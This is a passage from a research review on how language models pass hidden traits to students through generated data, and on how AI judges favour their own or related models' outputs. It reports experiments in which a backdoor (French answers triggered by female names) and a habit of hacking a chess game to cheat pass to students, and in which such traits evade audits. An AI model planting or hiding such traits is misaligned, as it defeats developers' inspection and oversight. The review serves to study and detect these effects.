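In language models, some teams find strong transfer where others find none. When a system prompt supplied the bias, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. Yet Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, raised Llama 3.1 students' preference for the teacher's animal to nearly 100%. The difference may be because Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 number lists, three times as many as Nief and colleagues, and searched for the best training settings.

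Whether a trait shows up can also depend on the system prompt used in testing. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested under the same prompt, the student named the wolf in up to 98% of answers. Under Qwen's usual prompt, it did so in about 1%, compared with 9% for the original model. A developer who tested only with the usual prompt would have missed the trait.

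Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's size is called its rank. They found the most transfer at middling ranks and none when they trained all the model's weights.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced this pattern to the use of the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait best. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats.

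Feng and colleagues suggest that a constrained student cannot memorise each list, so training favours a simple change that accounts for all of them, and a liking for cats may be such a change. For each set-up, they report the result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result. Still, small add-ons and large datasets are common choices.

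### Transfer between different models

Most teams confirm that transfer is strongest when teacher and student are built from the same base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Nemotron student on everyday answers from a Qwen teacher that was very good at counting letters. The student counted correctly 9.5% of the time, against 9.3% for a control. Nemotron could learn the task, since training on it directly raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

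Traits can also pass between models that don't share a base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small open models and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, and half of those exceeded their matched control by 35 percentage points or more. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% passed, typically by less than one point. The strongest cases often followed long training that also damaged the student's language.

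Tang and colleagues found that how often a teacher model uses each number can account for some of the transfer, even without any pattern in the numbers' order. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. In earlier work on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect.

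Ordinary prose can transmit traits more widely. Feng and colleagues review an experiment called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions and a filter removes every answer that refers to the preference. Students from other model families still acquired it. Later investigators found that the filtered answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and model judges could often recognise by reading. Traits that reach unrelated models may therefore be easier to catch by inspection than those that pass between closely related models.

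### Beyond favourite animals

A favourite animal is a simple trait, and Cloud and colleagues listed this among the limits of their study. Dubiński and colleagues, a group that includes some of the original researchers, have since tried harder ones:

| What the teacher did | Data the student saw | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% (before training) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
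| Answered in French if the prompt had a female name | Number lists | 0.0% (male names) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Tried to cheat at chess by hacking the game | Number lists | 10.9% (before training) | 58.3% | Nearly all games |

The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, so a tester who never typed a female name would not find it. In the chess experiment, students whose teachers lacked the cheating trait cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers was not enough to cause cheating.

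In the backdoor and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which contain far more information than the text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues used only text for the backdoor, they needed 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. Developers who distil from probabilities therefore have more reason to worry than those who buy or download finished text.

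Student models don't always inherit their teacher's attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. Attitude did matter for the colour crimson. The student of a crimson-loving teacher named it as a favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for the student of a crimson-hating teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that data from a teacher with one trait can also shift related traits in the student, so testing only for the teacher's known trait may miss some of what was passed on.

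### Traits that pass through a judge's choices

A model can pass on a trait by labelling data that another model wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote five number lists for each prompt. A judge, another copy of the same model, computed how much more probable each list became when the judge's own prompt said that it loved cats. The list whose probability rose most became "chosen" and the one whose probability rose least became "rejected". Training on these pairs raised the student's preference for the judge's favourite animal, and training with the labels swapped lowered it. Someone reading the chosen answers could notice a judge's preference for numbered lists, but not its preference for an animal.

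Subtracting the neutral judge's score isolates the bias far more cleanly than an ordinary pipeline would. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the full score as an RL reward. They detected transfer in 17 of 48 set-ups, but the shifts were very small, and in several of the 17 the student's choice of animal barely changed. They detected no transfer with judges from a different model family.

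In both studies, the judge's score came from the probability it gave to the text. Most judges write a verdict instead, and Magistrali and colleagues did only preliminary work on that case. For a pipeline like the repair company's, there is therefore less evidence of hidden transfer through the judge than from the generator.

### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about what happens inside a language model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the owl instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote, nearly all the transfer disappeared. The account also helps predict which traits will pass. For four animals, the direction failed to change the original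 model's preference, and the preference for those animals also failed to transfer.

Other results fit less well. Hadley and Gultepe found the teacher's direction in students of teachers steered with a vector, but not in students of teachers given only a system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a single vector for letter counting and got 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for the best student.

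It is also unclear why number lists would reflect a direction for owls. Hadley and Gultepe suspect that accidental connections in the weights are responsible. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma, a Google model, and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, whereas noise should weaken a signal that depends on learned meanings. Madl proposes that different traits pass between models by different mechanisms, which would explain why so many accounts have some support.

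### What inspection can miss

Suppose the repair company's generator has a hidden preference for one brand of boiler. The company deletes every answer that mentions the brand, and a plumber approves the rest. A student with the same base model could still come to favour that brand. Madl tested something close to this by excluding the names of commercial entities from what the student learned. The student's probability of producing an excluded name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level. Words with similar internal representations had carried the preference.

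Content checks are still needed to catch wrong facts, leaked tests and visible bias. They cannot establish that a dataset is free of its generator's traits, so the generator's identity, which a provenance record includes, also matters when assessing the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* version of the paper by Cloud and colleagues, similarly concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from.

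Knowing which model generated the data also makes better detection possible. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took number lists generated by teacher models that favored particular animals, then searched for the system prompt that made those lists most probable under the teacher's own base model. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When GPT-5.4-mini instead proposed prompts after being shown examples and scores, it found the right animal in none of 20. The successful method requires access to the base model's weights, which many commercial developers do not provide.

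Other methods examine the student after training. Amjith and colleagues could identify the trait from the changes in the weights of nearly every student they tested. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the weight changes caused by several datasets from one teacher. The datasets cover different tasks but carry the same trait, so what the weight changes have in common can reveal the trait even when nobody knows what to look for. These methods have worked mainly on simple traits. Madl found that a conditional tendency to agree with users passed to the student at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it.

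An auditor cannot certify a dataset once for every use, because Feng and colleagues got either almost no transfer or a great deal from the same lists, depending on how they trained the student model. It is unknown how much this matters in commercial training. The experiments usually take all their data from a single teacher with a deliberately installed trait, while commercial datasets are larger and more varied.

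Choosing a generator with a different base model from the learner's is a sensible precaution, but product names may not show which models are related. Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved earlier state of a model.

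## Judges and test sets that favour their own model family

How two models are related also matters when one grades the other. Suppose the repair company has a judge compare its own answers with a weaker model's, and the judge picks its own 80 times out of 100. The judge's plumbing advice may be better, the judge may be biased, or both. Self-preference is the credit a judge gives its own outputs beyond what their quality justifies. Family preference is the same excess credit for other models in the judge's family, as when one Qwen model grades another. To measure either, researchers have to separate the excess credit from differences in quality, and some early findings of bias shrank or disappeared once they did.

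### Holding the candidate fixed

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for family preference among four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A candidate from each family answered 194 prompts from public chat benchmarks. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own text and nobody trained a model on the verdicts, so neither self-preference nor preference leakage can explain the results.

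For each pair of answers, a judge assigns one unit of support. A candidate that wins in both orders gets all of it, and if the judge's choice changes when the order is reversed, each candidate gets half. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$. Each judge's four averages add up to 2, so an equal share is 0.5.

The obvious way to measure a judge's bias is to compare its support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three:

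$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c)$$

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460 on average, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By the combined verdicts of all the judges, Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families and Yi's were the weakest. Across the four families, the correlation between this difference and the strength of the family's answers was 0.95, so the difference alone does not show that the Qwen judge is heavily biased or that the Yi judge is neutral.

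The reason becomes clear when each average is split into parts:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength, meaning how far its support from all judges lies above or below 0.5. The remainder, $\gamma_{jc}$, is the extra support that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$. The strengths add up to zero, and so do the extras for each judge and for each candidate. Substituting them into the obvious score gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which still includes the candidate's strength, $b_f$.

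To remove the strength, Awuni and colleagues hold the candidate fixed and change the judge:

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

All four judges scored the same answers, so $b_f$ cancels. Qwen's answers received 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other three judges, a lift of 0.076. Yi's answers received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others, also a lift of 0.076, so the two judges favoured their own families equally. The obvious score was 0.084 too high for Qwen because its answers were strong, and 0.080 too low for Yi because its answers were weak.

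| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges | Corrected lift in points (95% interval) | Obvious score in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) | 6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) | 16 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) | 0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) | 6 |

The average lift is 6.7 percentage points. By the formula, about 5 of those points come from a judge giving its own family more support than the family's general strength would predict. The rest comes from the other three judges' biases. Support is limited, so when they favour their own candidates, less is left for the first judge's family.

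The lift stayed positive in all 72 variations of the analysis that Awuni and colleagues tried, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. It fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. Even the low figures could matter on a leaderboard, since the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of an AlpacaEval 2.0 snapshot was 1.09 points. That comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the leaderboard's win rate and the lift are different quantities.

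### Unstable verdicts and uncertain humans

When a judge in this panel saw the same two answers in the opposite order, it picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. The rate was 78.8% for the Gemma judge, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$ each time, independently, it picks different winners in the two orders with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is at most one half, so random wavering can't explain a higher rate. A judge that ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability $q$ picks different winners with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is at least one half. Gemma's rate fits a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time.

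Splitting the support equally when a judge reverses its verdict cancels a pure order effect, but also any family preference in that pair. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift rose to 21.1 points. They don't treat this as a better estimate, because many more of those pairs come from the stable Qwen judge than from the unstable Gemma judge. Still, more than half of the pairs behind the 6.7-point figure contribute zero to it by design.

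People also found these comparisons hard. Three researchers labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers, and Awuni and colleagues dropped one of the three under rules set in advance. The other two gave the same label to 266 pairs, or 66.5%. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.482, which means their agreement was slightly less than halfway between the roughly 35% expected by chance and perfect agreement. On those 266 pairs, the panel of judges matched the researchers' label 57.1% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have matched 42.1% of the time.

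These human labels are a check on quality from outside the panel. Adding them to the statistical model hardly changed the same-family effect, which rose from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. Large differences in quality therefore can't explain the effect, but smaller ones could, since two careful readers often disagreed about which answer was better.

### Gold judgments and judges that guess

Another approach is to compare a judge's verdicts on its own answers with an outside standard. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that a judge prefers its own answer as $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\delta$ is the difference in quality between the two answers, $b$ is the judge's bias and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO objective. A win rate mixes $\delta$ and $b$. Their measure subtracts the win rate that an unbiased judge would give:

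$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

In practice the unbiased judge is a majority vote of three other language models, called the gold judgment. For example, the gold judgment gave Qwen2.5-72B's answers a win rate of 54.5% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, and Llama gave them 50.0%. Qwen's score is 2.3 points above Llama's, which suggests mild self-preference, but 2.2 points below the gold judgment, which suggests the opposite. With 500 prompts, one standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.2 points, so neither difference is strong evidence of bias.

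The "gold" judgments are less reliable than their name suggests. They come from three language models and agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 sampled comparisons. If the three models share a preference with the judge being tested, the measure will count that preference as quality.

Chen and colleagues found much more self-preference in small models than in large ones. It was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion. Guessing could explain the larger figure. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones picks its own about half the time. If its answers should win only 8% of comparisons, guessing alone produces an apparent bias of 42 points.

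Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They take questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than the opponent's. They then replace the judge's answer with one from another model that is also worse than the opponent's, and have the judge compare again. The measure is the difference

$$\Delta(x) = p_{\text{own}}(x) - p_{\text{sub}}(x)$$

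where $p_{\text{own}}(x)$ is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer to question $x$ over the opponent's, and $p_{\text{sub}}(x)$ is the probability that it votes for the substitute over that same opponent's answer. A judge that merely guesses treats its own answer and the substitute alike, so the difference is zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the answers and gold judgments that Chen and colleagues had released. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the smallest Qwen model chose its own worse answers 49.8% of the time, and other models' worse answers just as often. The 14-billion version chose its own worse answers only 24.9% of the time, but that was 9.2 points more often than it chose other models' worse answers. For the 32-billion version the excess was 11.9 points. The trend with size therefore reverses, with self-preference appearing only in the larger models,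 even though they were better judges than the small ones.

Across reproductions of four earlier studies, only about half of the results remained statistically significant with this control. Many published figures for self-preference, particularly for small models, probably measure poor judgment instead.

### The likelihood explanation

One proposed cause of family preference is that judges favour text they can easily predict. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, so judges assigned about twice the probability to a typical token from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability advantage to their statistical model, the same-family coefficient shrank by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained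 statistically significant.

The 61% does not mean that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Two models trained on similar data may assign high probability to the same text and also favour the same qualities in answers. Those shared preferences could cause the verdicts, with predictability only correlated with them. Predictable text may also be better in some respects. In the kind of statistical model that Awuni and colleagues used, adding a variable can change a coefficient for purely mathematical reasons. They suggest testing the effect more directly by varying how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

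Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of two competing models in the same lively style, so the judges saw less of their own phrasing. Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. This is better evidence that wording matters, because the researchers changed the wording themselves. But the rewriting may also have narrowed the difference in quality between the two models, and that alone would lower the self-preference score of a judge that often guesses.

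### Objective criteria

Vague questions such as "which answer is better?" leave a judge room for subjective preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether self-preference bias disappears when every criterion has a definite answer. It uses IFEval, whose instructions a program can check (for instance, that a reply contains no commas), and LiveCodeBench, where the criteria are tests that code either passes or fails. Twelve models wrote answers and judged them one criterion at a time.

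Pombal and colleagues took the criteria that an answer had failed and measured how often the judge marked them as met. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient to every model.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but the paper reports only two as statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, most judges had a clear bias. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5, although Qwen3-235B showed no clear bias. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can have a ratio of 20 while making few errors, for example if it wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of everyone else's.

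The mistakes in a strong model's programs may simply be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard all twelve judges found them to assess. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in each of the two hardest groups. For gpt-oss-120B, it dropped to 1.13 in the hardest group, which is indistinguishable from no bias. Difficulty may therefore explain much of the effect for that model.

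This control does not rule out another explanation. A model that misreads a programming problem when it writes the code may misread it in the same way when it judges the code. It would then pass its own faulty program even if it had no preference for its own style. Objective criteria could not prevent the resulting inflated score, because the judge would be wrong about whether the program meets them.

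Both causes can affect judgments on subjective criteria. HealthBench grades medical conversations against human-written rubrics, and many of the criteria concern matters such as tone. No program can check those, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as their reference. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100 relative to its treatment of other models, and the smallest Gemma model raised its own by 10.9. The two Llama models judged their own failures more harshly than other models' failures. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

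The researchers also found that self-preference correlated with how well a judge could recognise its own outputs and with the length of those outputs, and less closely with how predictable the text was. This is some evidence against predictability as the main explanation, at least for judges that work through a rubric.

### Hiding the author's name

If recognition plays a part, hiding who wrote each answer seems like an easy safeguard. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this safeguard with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, then ranked the full set of answers to each question. The judges saw the answers in random order, without names.

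The main measure compares how different judges rank the same answer, as in the panel study. It is the average rank given by the other seven judges minus the rank given by the judge that wrote the answer. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did, out of a possible 7. All eight favoured themselves, though by very different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7.

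Win rates would have been a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first, and its bias by the main measure was a more ordinary 0.97 places. Scores can also mislead, because a strict judge can give every model low scores and still rank itself first. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

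The smallest effects may not be self-preference. The other judges ranked Qwen 3.8 27B's answers about seventh out of eight, so if the Qwen judge makes random mistakes, most of them will move its own answer up, because there is little room below. This could explain its bias of 0.32 places, but it can't explain the bias of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the other judges ranked near the middle, where random mistakes move an answer down about as often as up.

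Ansari and colleagues then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the author's name on every answer. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places without names to 1.15 with them, so hiding the names had not reduced self-preference. The judges must have been responding to something in the answers themselves, such as the style, layout or medical views expressed.

Some of this preference could be justified. Doctors have not yet finished rating the answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of its own answers may be correct and the other seven judges' ratings wrong. This seems unlikely to be true for most of the models, since they can't all deserve a higher place than the other judges give them.

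### A null result and what it could detect

Self-preference may disappear when judges have no writing style to respond to. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten current models the same list of 200 ready-made story ingredients, each a single sentence about a character, event, setting or style. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a story, and repeated the task 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. No selection contained any model's own prose, because every sentence came from the list.

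In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and a small Qwen model rated its own 0.90 points below. These differences don't isolate bias, because nearly every judge liked Kimi's selections. After controls for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, self-preference across all ten judges was 0.18 points. Excluding two judges that gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores reduced the estimate to 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

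That interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average bias among the remaining eight judges, but it is less informative about any one of them. When the analysis let the bias differ between judges, the average was again indistinguishable from zero, but the individual values varied widely, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point. Some judges may therefore favour themselves while others do the opposite, so that their biases cancel out in the average.

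The design removes all phrasing, so it can test whether judges favour their own choice of content, but not whether they prefer familiar phrasing. The choices were distinctive enough for this test, since a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The null result therefore doesn't contradict the medical study. Together, they suggest that much of self-preference depends on the text a model writes.

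Labels had a clear effect in this experiment, however. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, by about 0.4 points on average, regardless of who had made the selection. In the medical study, names made almost no difference. This may be because "your own" directly identifies the work as the judge's, while a product name does so only if the judge can recognise the name as its own. Judges in the medical study also had eight full answers to compare, which gave them much more information than a label. The safest course for the repair company is to leave out both kinds of label, though it should not expect much benefit.

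### When a model writes the test

A model can also bias an evaluation by writing the questions. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied tests that a single model both writes and grades. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and worked mainly on translation. Each model wrote 200 texts in a language with little training data, such as Bemba, Aymara or Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote them ranked the translations.

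The measure of bias is again a comparison that holds the candidate fixed:

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o \neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

Here $\theta_{i,o}$ is the average rank of model $i$ on the test made by model $o$, and $|M|$ is the number of models. Rank 1 is best, so a negative bias means a model does better on its own test than on the other models' tests. Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own test, 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT-4.1's. The average of the last two is 1.673, so Claude's bias is 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550.

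Each of the three models came first on the test it had made. Someone using one of these tests to choose a translation system would therefore have picked the model that made it.

To separate writing from grading, Xu and colleagues had MetricX-QE, a translation metric unrelated to the three models, score translations of the model-written texts. They also had the three models grade translations of texts that people had written. Averaged over translations into English, the results were as follows:

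| Model | Writes the test only | Grades only | Writes and grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.30 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.44 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.30 | −0.550 |

Writing a test and grading it can both introduce bias, and grading usually seems to contribute more. The paper concludes that the two biases compound, but only Claude showed more bias when doing both jobs than when doing either one alone. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, doing both produced more bias than writing the test alone but less than grading texts written by people. These comparisons are rough, since a second breakdown in the same paper puts Gemini's bias from test-writing at −0.17 instead of −0.124.

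A model could gain an advantage just by choosing what to translate, partly because models write repetitively in languages they know poorly. Although the prompt asked for varied topics and styles, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled its rivals' texts. The writing broke down into repeated phrases in 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, and a model translated its own broken text better than its rivals did.

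To test whether diversity affects the bias, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most repetitive and the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts. With MetricX-QE as the grader, Gemini's bias was −0.240 on its repetitive texts and −0.170 on its varied ones. GPT-4.1's was −0.296 and −0.195, and Claude's was −0.205 and 0.045. The bias was smaller on the varied texts for all three models, but it disappeared only for Claude.

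A model can also leave out material it handles poorly. When the models had to write a reference translation along with each text, they produced texts that were easier for them to translate. Gemini's error score on its own Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73.

Tests of this kind are more reliable in some languages. When the models wrote the texts in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no bias was larger than 0.15 in either direction. The tests are also more reliable when the models being tested differ widely in quality. All three models ranked the same three open-weight systems in the same order, because the differences among those systems were larger than the bias. Tests are least trustworthy when a model writes in a language it handles poorly and ranks itself against models of similar quality. Human test sets are also hardest to find in these cases.

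Writing in English does not fully prevent this bias. On open-ended chat prompts, Gemini's bias was −0.018 in English and −0.385 in Bemba, as the theory predicts, but GPT-4.1's was nearly the same in both languages (−0.205 in English and −0.218 in Bemba).

### Wrong answer keys

Tests with exact answers need no judge, but they can still favour the model that wrote the questions and answer key. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding. To adjust for difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy on a test by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. They then compared this ratio on the model's own test with its ratio on a human-written test. On average, the ratio was higher on the model's own test, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With that gain, a model that was average on the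 human-written mathematics test would score about 10% above average on its own.

Most of the gain a model got on a test it wrote came from wrong answers in the key. If a model puts 10 wrong answers in a key of 100 and repeats the same mistakes when it takes the test, it gets 10 marks it doesn't deserve, while a model that answers those questions correctly loses 10. In mathematics, Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias to wrong keys, 18% to the choice of questions and 15% to their phrasing. The 18% figure is less certain because OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators in that part of the analysis.

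The difference in tasks can explain why phrasing has only a small share here when the character of the text mattered a good deal in the translation study. A mathematics question has one right answer however its author words it, while a translator has to deal with the peculiarities of the source text.

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy called Silencer, which combines several generators. Silencer pools the models' ideas for topics and has them rephrase one another's questions and check one another's answer keys. It then merges their tests, giving less weight to any test whose results differ from those of the merged one. In mathematics, this reduced the self-bias from 0.121 to 0.014 but used about 30% more tokens. Across all the settings they tried, the average correlation with results on human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

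Most of the reduction came from merging the tests. Pooling, rephrasing and checking the questions brought the mathematics figure down only to 0.100, and merging then lowered it to 0.022. A merged test dilutes each model's advantage because the model's own questions are only a fraction of the total, but merging doesn't correct the questions themselves. As graded by o3-mini, 87.7% of the answers in the mathematics keys were right before the generators checked one another's work, and 89.2% were right afterwards. If all the generators make the same error, the merged test will favour none of them but will still mark correct answers wrong.

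## How a judge's preferences reach the model it later grades

Suppose the repair company has GPT-4o write its training answers, fine-tunes a small Mistral model on them, and then has GPT-4o compare that model's answers with a rival's. The Mistral model has learned to write somewhat like GPT-4o, so GPT-4o may score its answers too highly. A check for self-preference or family preference wouldn't detect this, because GPT-4o isn't grading its own text and Mistral models don't belong to its family.

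Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this effect its name and measured it. Their definition compares two judges of the same student:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_J(y)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[S_{J'}(y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is an answer by the student, $S_J$ is the score from a judge related to the generator, and $S_{J'}$ is the score from an unrelated judge that assesses quality equally well. Both judges score the same answers, so the student's quality cannot explain the difference. A suitable second judge is hard to find, because one that is just stricter would also satisfy the inequality.

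### Three kinds of relatedness

The generator and the judge can be the same model. One can inherit from the other if developers fine-tuned it from the other's weights or trained it on the other's outputs. The two can also belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and so share much of their design and training data.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of model judges, describes related generators and judges as typical in alignment work, where developers often use an off-the-shelf model or an earlier version of their own model as the judge. Li and colleagues point out that three popular chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, all used GPT-4 as the judge and ranked models distilled from GPT models.

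Many open judges are small models trained on GPT-4's verdicts, and they can inherit its preference for its own answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained one Mistral-7B judge on verdicts from GPT-4 and another on verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested both on pairs in which GPT-4 had been told to write badly and had produced the worse answer. The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts picked the better answer only 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the other, although it was slightly more accurate on a set of ordinary comparisons with human labels. The bias persisted when Liu and colleagues kept only the training examples on which both teachers had reached the same verdict, so the written explanations accompanying GPT-4's verdicts must have carried some of it.

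### The leakage score

To measure leakage, Li and colleagues put two students in a head-to-head contest and have both of their teachers judge it. Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$. The term for student $i$ is

$$T_i = \frac{W(i,i) - A_i}{A_i}, \qquad A_i = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2}$$

and the leakage score is the average of $T_i$ and $T_j$. If the related judge gives a student 60% and the unrelated judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the student's term is $(60-50)/50 = 20\%$. Without ties, the other student gets 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the rival judge, so its term and the final score are also 20%. In a symmetrical case like this one, the score equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges' verdicts.

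On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. GPT-4o's rate for its own student was 19.9% above the average of the two judges' rates, and Gemini's rate for its own student was 16.9% above the corresponding average. The mean of these two figures gives a score of 18.4%. Each judge favored its own student, so a developer choosing between the two would have picked whichever one had learned from the judge.

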